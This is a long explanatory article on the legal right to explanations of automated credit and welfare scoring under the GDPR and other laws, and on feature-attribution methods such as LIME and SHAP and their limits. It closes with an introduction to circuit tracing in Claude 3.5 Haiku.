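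In October 2019 a federal court held that this was not enough for CK to understand how D&B had arrived at her score. D&B still gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty. CK then took the city to court. The Vienna judges noticed that D&B's information showed CK had very good credit standing, although the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't pay €10 a month.

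Saying that a score uses "equal weighting" explains little, even when it is true. Suppose an agency gives each applicant points for three inputs and averages them, and a phone company requires an average of at least 60.

| Input | Fewer points | More points |
|---|---|---|
| Time in present job | Under one year: 40 | One year or more: 70 |
| Time at present address | Under two years: 35 | Two years or more: 80 |
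| Unpaid bills in the past year | One or more: 10 | None: 60 |

An applicant with six months in the job, one year at the address and no unpaid bills scores (40 + 35 + 60) / 3 = 45 and is refused the contract. The agency could truthfully tell this person that the inputs had equal weighting, but it could tell every other applicant the same. That explanation also doesn't show how much the inputs differ in influence. Passing the one-year mark in the job would raise the average by 10 to 55, and the applicant would still be refused. Passing the two-year mark at the address would raise it by 15 to 60, just enough for a contract.

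The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum D&B would have to disclose: the personal data behind each factor, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. In the example, the values are 40, 35 and 60, and the intervals are the one-year and two-year bands. With all four items, CK could have answered the three questions about her score herself. The expert also wanted a list of scores D&B had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the company had described the rule correctly.

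### What the Court of Justice required

D&B had a duty to explain even though it had not refused the contract itself. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when accepting or rejecting customers.

The judges based their 2025 interpretation on the explanation's purpose, which is to help people use their GDPR right to contest many automated decisions. People can't do this properly unless they understand the reasons for a decision. A company therefore has to explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

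The judgment is strict about inputs, since the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The same article of the GDPR gives them a separate right to check whether those data are correct. CK could use that right to obtain the profile D&B had actually drawn up for the phone operator.

The judges ruled that a company can't explain how the inputs become a result by just sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Nor can it use complexity as an excuse for not explaining. The explanation must cover what was actually done, so D&B would also have to explain why the real assessment came out differently from the equally weighted one it had described to CK.

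The objection to disclosing only a formula is plainly right for a model like Rotterdam's, with its 500 trees. It is less obviously right for a short formula such as the one-line credit score, and the judges wrote only about complex ones. But they didn't give CK a right to the formula either, and they cited official guidelines under which a company need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. That rule suits a customer who wants a reason, but an expert acting for the customer would often learn more from the formula than from the explanation.

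On the third question, the judges suggested that a national court could accept information about how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. In the example, the agency might write, "With two years at your address, you would have scored 60 and been accepted." A company can produce such a statement for any model it can run, even one as complex as Rotterdam's.

The weakness of this approach is that the company chooses which change to report. The agency could also truthfully write that the applicant would have scored 70 with two years at the address and one year in the job, which wrongly suggests that the applicant needs both. Langenbucher and Bauer ask in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring* whether the ruling truly enhances transparency. It will do so only if national courts require companies to report changes that are small,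 realistic and sufficient, a requirement the judgment does not state explicitly.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because access and secrecy must be weighed against each other case by case. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must now give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

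German law used to be much more favourable to credit agencies. Blasek (2025) recalls that in 2014, before the GDPR, the country's highest civil court classed the score formula, the weighting of its elements and the choice of comparison groups as trade secrets that outweighed the interest in transparency. Those secrets included most of what a person would need to understand how the inputs were combined. Under the new procedure, the person may still not see the formula, but an independent authority or court can compare it with the company's explanation. This may be the most useful part of the judgment, since D&B's explanation did not match its own assessment, provided the authority or court has experts who can make the comparison.

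An Austrian court soon had to use the procedure. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the Federal Administrative Court ruled in May 2025 on a complaint from December 2018. The credit agency claimed trade secrecy but, despite repeated requests, never specified which information was secret or handed it over for review. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain itself. The agency had earlier maintained that it held no specific scoring data on the complainant, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent other companies a score for that person in 2016 and 2018.

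### An electricity contract cancelled within a minute

Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority warned credit agencies in a circular that it would apply the new standard immediately (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It wrote that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, that an explanation had to deal with the individual case, and that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

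The authority's most detailed application of the standard so far is a decision of September 2025. A man had applied for an energy contract with the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft and received a welcome email, followed within a minute by a second message rejecting him because of his credit rating. The supplier had automatically fetched his score from the credit agency KSV1870, whose higher scores mean higher risk. The man said his score was 403. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) understood from a later letter by the supplier that it automatically rejected anyone with a score of 400 or more.

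KSV1870 had sent the man a list of the variables that could enter the score and told him that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority called this trivial because no other effect is conceivable. KSV1870 had also given the direction of the effect for some variables, for example that payment problems lower a person's creditworthiness and property raises it, but the authority said anyone could have guessed this.

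It ordered KSV1870 to state which of the man's data it had used and the mathematical and statistical principles of the calculation. The company also had to explain, in terms an average person could understand, how important each input was and how it had influenced the result. This went further than the Court of Justice, which had suggested that it might be enough to explain how a different input would have changed the result. Complying is easy when the score is a sum of points, but much harder for a boosted-tree model like Rotterdam's, where the company would probably have to estimate each input's importance.

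The authority ordered the supplier to give an explanation too, although it found the supplier's automatic refusals lawful. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and spending half an hour checking each by hand would have required about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870 had no such justification because it had no contract with the man, so the authority barred it from calculating scores about him for automated decisions without his consent. KSV1870 could challenge the decision in court, which would normally suspend the orders.

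Explanations from both companies matter because neither had the whole answer. KSV1870 knew how the man's data produced a score just above the limit, and the supplier knew the limit. When he protested, the supplier offered him a contract on different terms in January 2024, but by then he had signed a less favourable one elsewhere. KSV1870 later rechecked his score by hand and gave him a better score.

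### A right that depends on a decision

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since limited who can demand an explanation. In June 2026 it ruled on the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain the score, and a lower court had upheld the order because companies could use the score to decide about him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's ruling, confirming its December 2025 ruling that this possibility is not enough. The lower court had to establish that someone had made a specific decision about the man, that the score had strongly influenced the decision, and that the decision had seriously affected him.

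This follows the wording of the GDPR fairly closely, since the right concerns automated decisions and not scores in general. But the right can be hard to use in practice. A customer who isn't offered the option to pay by instalments may never learn that a score was the reason, and someone who wants to understand a score before applying for a mortgage can't use the right because there is no decision yet. The man in the case first asked for his information in April 2021, and five years later the courts still had not settled whether he was entitled to an explanation.

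In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, the LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court, held that if a company pays for an agency's services, courts should presume that the score strongly influenced the company's decision unless there is proof to the contrary. This makes proof easier for a customer who knows about a refusal but can't see how the company used the score. It would not have helped the mail-order customer, because the Austrian lower court had not identified a decision.

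It is unclear whether CK has received a proper explanation. The Court of Justice only interpreted the GDPR and left the Vienna court to decide exactly what D&B has to tell her.

### Other duties to explain

Other laws put the emphasis elsewhere. The table compares what a person can learn under five of them.

| Law | Which inputs? | How does the system combine them? | What would change the result? |
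|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the D&B judgment | Yes | The principles, in plain language | Possibly, as a way of explaining |
| French administrative code | Yes, with their sources | Yes, including the weighting in the person's case | Not required |
| US credit law | Only the principal reasons | No | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision | The system's role in the decision | Not required |
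| California's privacy rules | To some extent | The logic behind the person's result | Not required |

The French duty is the most precise. Article R.311-3-1-2 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, in force since September 2017, applies to individual decisions by public bodies. On request, the body must state how far and in what way an algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, and the operations it carried out. It must also give the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, as applied to the person's situation. If a public body used the invented score, the applicant would learn that they got 40, 35 and 60 points and that each counted for a third. They might not learn that two years at the address would bring 80 points, because that band does not apply to them. The duty does not override secrets protected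 by law.

France also restricts which systems a public body may rely on. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the Constitutional Council held that a public body can't base an individual administrative decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and validation of the body responsible for it. This is much narrower than a ban on machine learning, because a model whose parameters stay fixed after training doesn't revise its own rules, however hard it is to read. The ban would not cover CNAF's score, which the agency freezes for several years. The same decision also requires the body to be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system treated their case, which is a stricter condition for inscrutable models.

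The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders in the United States to give reasons for refusing credit since 1977. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the specific principal reasons, so a lender can't merely state that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. One method it describes is to choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed.

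Suppose the people who barely pass the invented score average 65 points for their job, 65 for their address and 50 for their bills. The refused applicant is 25 points below them on the job and 30 below on the address, so the letter would list length of residence and length of employment. The lender need not say how or why either factor counted against the applicant. The applicant could easily conclude from the letter that a year in the job would be enough, when it would only bring them to 55. The American duty is still easier to use than the European one in an important respect, because the lender has to give the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It also applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

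Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring, to make a decision about them. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone whose file an official checked only briefly before agreeing with the software. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on those rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so a postponement would probably delay the right in practice.

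California's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare in which the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A consumer can ask for the logic, the result in their own case and how the business used that result. Businesses may leave out trade secrets and, unlike under the D&B judgment, don't have to show them to a regulator first. The underlying privacy law also largely exempts data covered by federal credit-reporting and financial-privacy laws, so a dispute like CK's might well fall outside the Californian rules.

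### Whether people get an answer

Legal rights to information are only useful if organisations respond to requests. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies in France of whether they do. In 2023 the researchers, a team of lawyers and computer scientists, chose 14 algorithms that public bodies and companies used in making decisions, ranging from a metro turnstile to a system that estimates the risk of tax fraud. For each algorithm, they requested information under one or more of three rights: to its logic under data-protection law, to its rules and main characteristics under the administrative code, and to its source code.

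The team's fourteen requests drew six substantive replies, five of them refusals. Only Pôle Emploi, the public employment service, disclosed anything, sending the source code of a system that sorts jobseekers' emails by priority. The Court of Justice would be unlikely to accept source code alone as an explanation to a jobseeker. Fourteen requests are too few to estimate a general success rate, and they predate the D&B judgment, but the team got these results despite knowing exactly which laws to cite.

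For their second study, Ducros and colleagues collected 163 French administrative court rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 that dealt with the administrative code's article on algorithmic decisions. Of these, 161 were about social benefits, mostly demands that people repay money they should not have received. The claimants argued that the demands were unlawful because they did not disclose the use of an algorithm, a disclosure the code requires. The argument succeeded once, before a court in Cergy-Pontoise in December 2022.

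Most courts rejected it by separating the choice of whom to check from the decision that followed. They reasoned that even if an algorithm had picked out the household, an inspector then examined the file and decided that the household owed money, so the repayment demand was not based on an algorithm. In five rulings, the judges faulted claimants for failing to prove that an algorithm was involved, which is nearly impossible if the administration has not mentioned it. In 37, they treated the missing notice as a formality that could not make the decision unlawful. The French Senate had insisted on the notice in 2016 because people who don't know about an algorithm can't ask how it works.

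The separation is defensible for the amount of a debt. If a household was overpaid by €900, the debt is the same whether a score or a random draw led to the check. But the separation leaves the household without an explanation of why it was checked, which is the decision the score influenced.

The single success in 163 rulings does not measure how often access requests fail, because nearly all the claimants were trying to cancel a debt and used the missing notice as one argument among several. About 65 of them won at least partly on some other ground. One lawyer with an interest in digital law represented the claimants in 90% of the cases, so the sample largely shows how judges responded to that lawyer's argument and how rarely anyone else tries it. The researchers found only two judgments on access to source code in the whole period.

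Ducros and colleagues suggest that claimants might do better to challenge the decision to target them than the later repayment demand. They are cautious about relying on the SCHUFA ruling for this, since that ruling treats a score as a decision separate from the one that follows. The organisations suing CNAF are using a similar argument against its scoring system as a whole.

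## Estimating the weight of each input in an opaque model

Companies with an opaque model usually use feature attribution to estimate how important each input was to a person's score. The Austrian authority ordered KSV1870 to explain the importance of each input.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) estimated the weight of each input in a decision to refuse a loan. They trained a boosted decision tree model on records from Lending Club, an online lending platform, to estimate the risk of default from five inputs, and assumed that the lender accepts 15% of applications. The model rejected a high-income borrower whose estimated risk was 0.28, compared with an average of 0.14 for all applicants. The borrower might ask why the estimate was so far above average, or what to change to get the loan. The most popular attribution methods explain the gap from the average, but people often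 misread the result as advice about what to change.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a method that approximates a model's behavior near one applicant with a simple linear formula. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits the formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. Each slope in the formula is the estimated weight of one input.

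The two-unit credit network is small enough to try this by hand. For the applicant with £600 a week and £5,000 of debts, if the software changes only the income, copies at £500, £600 and £700 score 180, 150 and 120. The fitted line therefore falls by 30 points for each extra £100, which is the correct weighting near this applicant. If the software instead uses copies at every £100 from £300 to £900 and counts them equally, the best line falls by only 15 points per £100, because it also covers incomes where the score is flat or rising. Someone has to decide how much the copies may differ from the applicant, and the best choice depends on what the applicant wants to know.

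### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a group's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built them into a method called SHAP, which treats the model's inputs as the members and its score as the earnings.

The calculation starts from a baseline, such as another applicant, and changes the inputs one at a time to those of the person whose score needs explaining. It credits each input with the resulting change in the score. That change can depend on which inputs were changed earlier, so the method averages it over every possible order.

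Suppose the baseline is the applicant with £400 a week and £1,000 of debts, who scores 325 on the two-unit network. The applicant with £600 and £5,000 scores 150, which is 175 points lower.

| Order of changes | Effect of income | Effect of debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debts | +90 (325 to 415) | −265 (415 to 150) |
| Debts, then income | −50 (200 to 150) | −125 (325 to 200) |
| Average | +20 | −195 |

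For any number of inputs n, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's values, so the right-hand bracket is the change in score from adding i to S. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n! is the number of possible orders of all n inputs. The left-hand bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For example, with three inputs, one of the six orders has a given input first and i second, and the formula gives 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

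The shares always add up to the gap between the score and the baseline, here 20 − 195 = −175, because every order starts at the baseline and ends at the applicant's score. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values combine this property with two others: an absent input gets no share, and an input's share can't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

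But the share of +20 for income is easy to misread, because a pay rise of £100 would lower this applicant's score by 30 points. The share is positive because it averages two effects of income over a range that starts £200 below the applicant's. Over that range, the score rises by 90 points for someone with small debts and falls by 50 for someone with large ones.

### Two models with the same shares

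Two invented models show why the inputs' shares alone can't reveal a system's logic. Both models assign penalty points based on a late payment (A) and high debt (B). The joint model gives points only if A and B are both present, while the separate model gives points for each.

| Late payment (A) | High debt (B) | Joint model | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 5 |
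| No | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an applicant has both problems and the baseline applicant has neither. In the joint model, the first problem counted adds nothing and the second adds 10 points, so each problem's share, averaged over both orders, is 5. In the separate model, each problem adds 5 points in either order. The lender would report "late payment 5, high debt 5" for both models.

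Yet clearing the late payment lowers the joint score by 10 points and the separate score by 5. If the lender refuses everyone with 5 points or more, the applicant has to solve one problem under the joint model and both under the separate one. A model that gave 10 points in total for having one or both problems would also produce shares of 5 and 5, but clearing only the late payment wouldn't change the score. The separate model is the only one of the three in which the late payment's share equals the effect of clearing it. That model is additive, like Amsterdam's curves without the two-input terms.

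*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes giving credit to groups of inputs. That would solve the problem here, since giving 10 points to A and B together describes the joint model exactly. It is less practical for a larger model, because 15 inputs form 105 pairs and more than 32,000 larger groups.

### Choosing the baseline

The shares also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If the baseline in the joint model is someone with high debt but no late payment, A gets all 10 points and B gets none, even though the model and the applicant have not changed.

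Merrick and Taly found a similar effect for the refused borrower, using the average of many baselines:

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk in the comparison group | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |

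Each column adds up to 0.28, apart from rounding. The borrower's credit score, income and debt ratio appear irrelevant in the comparison with all applicants, but account for 0.07 of the gap in the comparison with people who got loans. Both columns are correct, but the comparison with accepted applicants is more useful to someone who wants a loan. *Do not explain without context* (2021) likewise recommends comparing a loan applicant with people who repaid.

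Averaging over many baselines can hide an important input. In Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the hour of day had an average share of only 3 rentals in a prediction of 210. But it had the largest share in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual records. Its share was positive in some comparisons and negative in others, so the values mostly cancelled out in the average.

### Inputs that go together

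Another problem in comparing an applicant with a whole population is how to fill in the inputs not yet set to the applicant's values. Suppose two credit agencies record late payments, and their records always agree. Half of all applicants have a late payment. A model ignores agency 2 and gives 10 points if agency 1 reports a late payment. The average score is 5, so an applicant with a late payment scores 5 points above average.

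The marginal method fills in missing inputs at random from the whole population. Adding agency 2's record then never changes the expected score, so agency 1 gets a share of 5 and agency 2 gets 0. The conditional method fills them in only from people who match the applicant on the known inputs. Because agency 2's record reveals agency 1's, the expected score rises to 10 whichever record is added first. Each agency therefore gets a share of 2.5, although the model uses only agency 1's record.

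Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example like this to argue for the marginal method. The conditional method's mistake can matter a great deal in a discrimination case. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that recommends every man and no women. Most of the men in their example are good at lifting and none of the women are, so the conditional method gives "male" and "good lifter" equal shares. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show the same error with real data. They trained a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs, and the conditional method gave credit to the other seven. They conclude that the proof of uniqueness means little when the calculation can be set up in so many ways.

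The marginal method also has a weakness, which *shapr* (2025) emphasises. It runs the model on combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur. In the example with two agencies, half of the combinations it tries describe people with a late payment at only one agency, and no such people exist. This does no harm in that example, but a complex model can give strange outputs for cases unlike any in its training data, and the method includes those outputs in its average.

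*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) suggests choosing between the conditional and marginal methods according to purpose. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, of which 40 caused the response to a drug, the conditional method found more of the 40, as a biologist would want, because it spreads credit among genes that carry the same information. Someone asking about a system's logic should prefer the marginal method, since it never credits an input that the model ignores.

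The same difference in purpose also weakens the criticism in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that SHAP and LIME credit inputs that have no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose a lender's figure for monthly pay includes one-off bonuses, and the model subtracts the bonus to get the regular pay. The bonus may have nothing to do with repayment, but the model uses it, so giving it a share correctly describes the model.

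### What the impossibility theorems prove

The income share of +20 was a poor guide to the effect of a pay rise. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in PNAS) proves that this can happen for any applicant and any question about how a model responds to nearby changes in an input.

The main theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear. A method is complete if the inputs' shares add up to the difference between the model's score for the case and its average score over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the case.

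The theorem also requires a type of model flexible enough to behave in any of the ways in question near the applicant and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks can do this. Finally, the baseline must include some values outside the range the question is about.

Under these assumptions, no rule for answering the question from the shares alone can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. For example, a model whose only input is weekly income might give an applicant on £500 a score of 400 and the baseline, someone on £800, a score of 500. Completeness then fixes income's share at −100. But near £500, the score could either rise or fall by 5 points for every extra £10 and still reach 500 at £800. A rule that uses only the share to predict whether a small pay rise would help has the same chance of answering "yes" in both cases, because the share is the same. If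 that chance is 80%, the rule has an 80% chance of being right when the score rises but only a 20% chance when it falls.

The full proof generalises this trick. For any behaviour near the applicant and any share, it constructs a model that has both by bending the line outside the nearby range until the average over the baseline gives that share. The same construction works when there are other inputs because, by linearity, the input's share depends only on its own function.

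This result concerns the worst case, and a lender's model was not built to defeat SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the model was sensitive to the input at all, within 10% of the input's range on either side. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and the model's plain slope did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images. The tabular networks were small, so these results are good evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived models. They don't count against using SHAP to describe the gap from a baseline, which is what the shares measure.

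The theorems don't rule out reliable answers for linear models, or for tiny changes, where the slope is enough. Direct testing also remains possible, because a tester sees the model's outputs instead of a summary of them. A lender can check whether £100 more a week would have got an applicant the loan by running the model once with the higher income.

Broader questions take more runs. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's output ever changes by more than ε when an input changes by up to δ. If the output can't change more than L times as fast as the input, n runs with random values will detect a sensitive model with a probability of at least:

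1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a detection probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and the test never raises a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs changed together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten inputs, which is still manageable for most credit models.

### The cost of exact shares

The Shapley formula requires a score for every possible set of inputs, and n inputs form 2ⁿ sets. With a single baseline, Amsterdam's model, which has 15 inputs, would need 32,768 runs, and Rotterdam's, which has 315, would need a 95-digit number of runs.

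*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact marginal shares can be computed in a reasonable time for linear regression, single decision trees and models that add up the results of many trees. Rotterdam's total, before the software scales it to between 0 and 1, is a sum of this kind. But if the trees produce only a class, such as "investigate" or "don't investigate", the problem becomes intractable, meaning that no known method keeps the computing time manageable in the worst cases. It is also intractable for neural networks, even with a single baseline. The conditional method is harder still and can be intractable even for one decision tree.

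*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) has since extended exact calculation to a broader family of models. It also identifies width, the number of units in a layer, as the main obstacle to exact calculation in a simplified type of neural network.

For other models, the software estimates the shares from a sample, and the error can be large. Merrick and Taly used 100 records as baselines and got a share of −10 for the hour in their bicycle model, with a 95% range from −36 to 15. When they used all their test records, the range was 0 to 5, so a company that reported only the −10 would have got the direction wrong.

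### When methods disagree

Most people who use these methods run more than one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that rated criminal defendants on seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in orders that tended towards opposites. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images divided into regions.

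Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Two methods can give the same input different weights and both be correct. For the applicant with £5,000 of debts, LIME with nearby copies gives income a weight of −30 per £100, while income's Shapley share is +20. The LIME weight is the effect of a small pay rise, and the Shapley figure is income's share of the gap from a particular baseline. A practitioner who knows which of these the applicant asked about can choose between them.

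Recent work on credit finds that the problem persists. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied SHAP and LIME to a model trained on a dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The methods shared eight of their top ten inputs but ordered roughly three in ten pairs differently. Income raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. Pratama and Tseng also treat this as a sign of instability, but it need not be one, because shares measure the distance from an average, and even a simple formula would give people with high and low incomes opposite signs.

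They also gave the shares to Phi-2, a small language model, and asked it to write the reasons for the score. In one case that they checked, its explanation reversed the direction of three of the four main inputs. This finding is more troubling than their other one for anyone who receives an explanation in prose. A larger model might do better, but a lender would still have to check the text against the shares.

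Shares can also change when a lender retrains its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest inputs kept similar ranks, while the ranks of the others varied a lot. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that some of this instability is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. Retraining on the same data from a different random start can produce two equally good models, one that relies mainly on income and one that relies mainly on debt relative to income. A ranking that stays the same for both models must therefore be wrong about one of them or rank the two inputs as tied.

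Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings of inputs in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the shares over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but left interchangeable inputs tied. They describe a lender's main reason for a refusal in these conditions as a coin flip. That is too strong as a criticism of one applicant's explanation, which can be right about the model that refused the loan even if next year's model works differently. An average over 25 models might be wrong about that model.

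### Debugging and narrow questions

Defenders of attribution reply that it works when people ask a precise question and choose a method that fits it. Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's creators, tested this on Lending Club data. They ranked each applicant's inputs by marginal share and by conditional share, then set the inputs to their averages one at a time in each order. The estimated risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This supports choosing the marginal method but is little evidence about complex models, because they used logistic regression. In that type of model, an input's marginal share is exactly the change in the log of the odds from setting that input to its average, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to lower the estimated risk more.

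The evidence on whether explanations help with debugging comes from experiments in which people used them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, people without expertise used LIME to pick which of two models would work better on new data. They also used it to improve a poor model that sorted messages from online discussion groups, by finding inputs it should not have relied on. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that, across three tasks with image models, attribution helped people detect bias and classify leaves but did not help with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Some of the methods that scored best on a standard measure of faithfulness were among the least useful to people, so a developer can't choose a method by that score alone.

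Critics take a similar position. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every method of this kind depends on assumptions, and recommends that people who publish shares report those assumptions. For a loan, they would need to state at least the comparison group and how the software filled in missing inputs.

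Attribution suits debugging because a developer can check each lead. If a developer suspects from the shares that a model detects disease from a watermark on an X-ray, they can remove the watermark and run the model again, and a false lead wastes only a little time. A refused applicant can't check leads this way because they have no access to the model. The lender can check them instead by using the shares to choose a few inputs, changing those inputs and running the model again. For the applicant with a late payment and high debt, a single run without the late payment would return 0 from the joint model and 5 from the separate one.

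## Tracing the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, but it doesn't show the steps in between. Access to all of a language model's parameters exposes every step, but is of limited help in understanding them, because a single parameter, such as 0.013, only scales the signal from one unit to another, and nobody gave either unit a name or a purpose.

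A reader can't answer any of the three questions at this level. The model's inputs are tokens, and its parameters can process any text, so the parameters don't show which words in a prompt matter to an answer. They also don't show how much a word counts, because that depends on which units are active, as it did for income in the two-unit credit network. To find out which prompts would produce a given answer, a reader would have to run the model, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts.

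In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two papers on finding structure that people can read inside a model, at a level between single parameters and whole answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing a model's internal steps on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

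### A stand-in with more readable parts

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. The layers between them are made of units, usually called neurons, that process the information at each position. It is hard to describe the model's steps by labeling its neurons, because many neurons are active in texts that seem to have nothing in common. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over several of them.

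A small invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a network passes only two numbers from one layer to the next, and uses them to record which of three topics a text is about:

| Topic | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Sport | 0 | 1 |
| Music | 1 | 1 |

A neuron that responds to the first number is active for both Texas and music, so it is hard to label. But three new units can separate the topics:

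- Texas = first number − second number, or 0 if that is negative
- sport = second number − first number, or 0 if that is negative
- music = first number + second number − 1, or 0 if that is negative

Each of these units is active for only one topic. The arrangement works as long as the topics rarely occur together. If a text about sport in Texas set both numbers to 1, the music unit would switch on by mistake.

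Ameisen and colleagues trained a much larger set of units like these, called a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the model's neurons. Each unit reads the information arriving at one layer and helps to reproduce what the neurons in that layer and later ones produce. Training penalised the transcoder for differing from the real neurons and for having many active units. The version for Haiku has 30 million units, of which an average of only 235 are active at each token. Many are active only in texts with something recognisable in common, such as a mention of Texas. The units are the researchers' best estimate of the model's internal features.

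### Drawing a graph for one prompt

The researchers run the model on a prompt, note which internal features are active, and calculate how strongly each one drives the others:

influence of A on B = activity of A × weight from A to B

The weight adds up the direct routes from A to B, as in the two-unit network. All the influences on an internal feature add up to its total input, and it becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Here are some invented numbers for an internal feature that makes the word "Austin" more probable, with a threshold of 2:

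| Source | Activity | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| "Say a capital" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sport | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

The total is above 2, so the "Austin" feature is active. Without Texas the total would be 0.6, and it would switch off.

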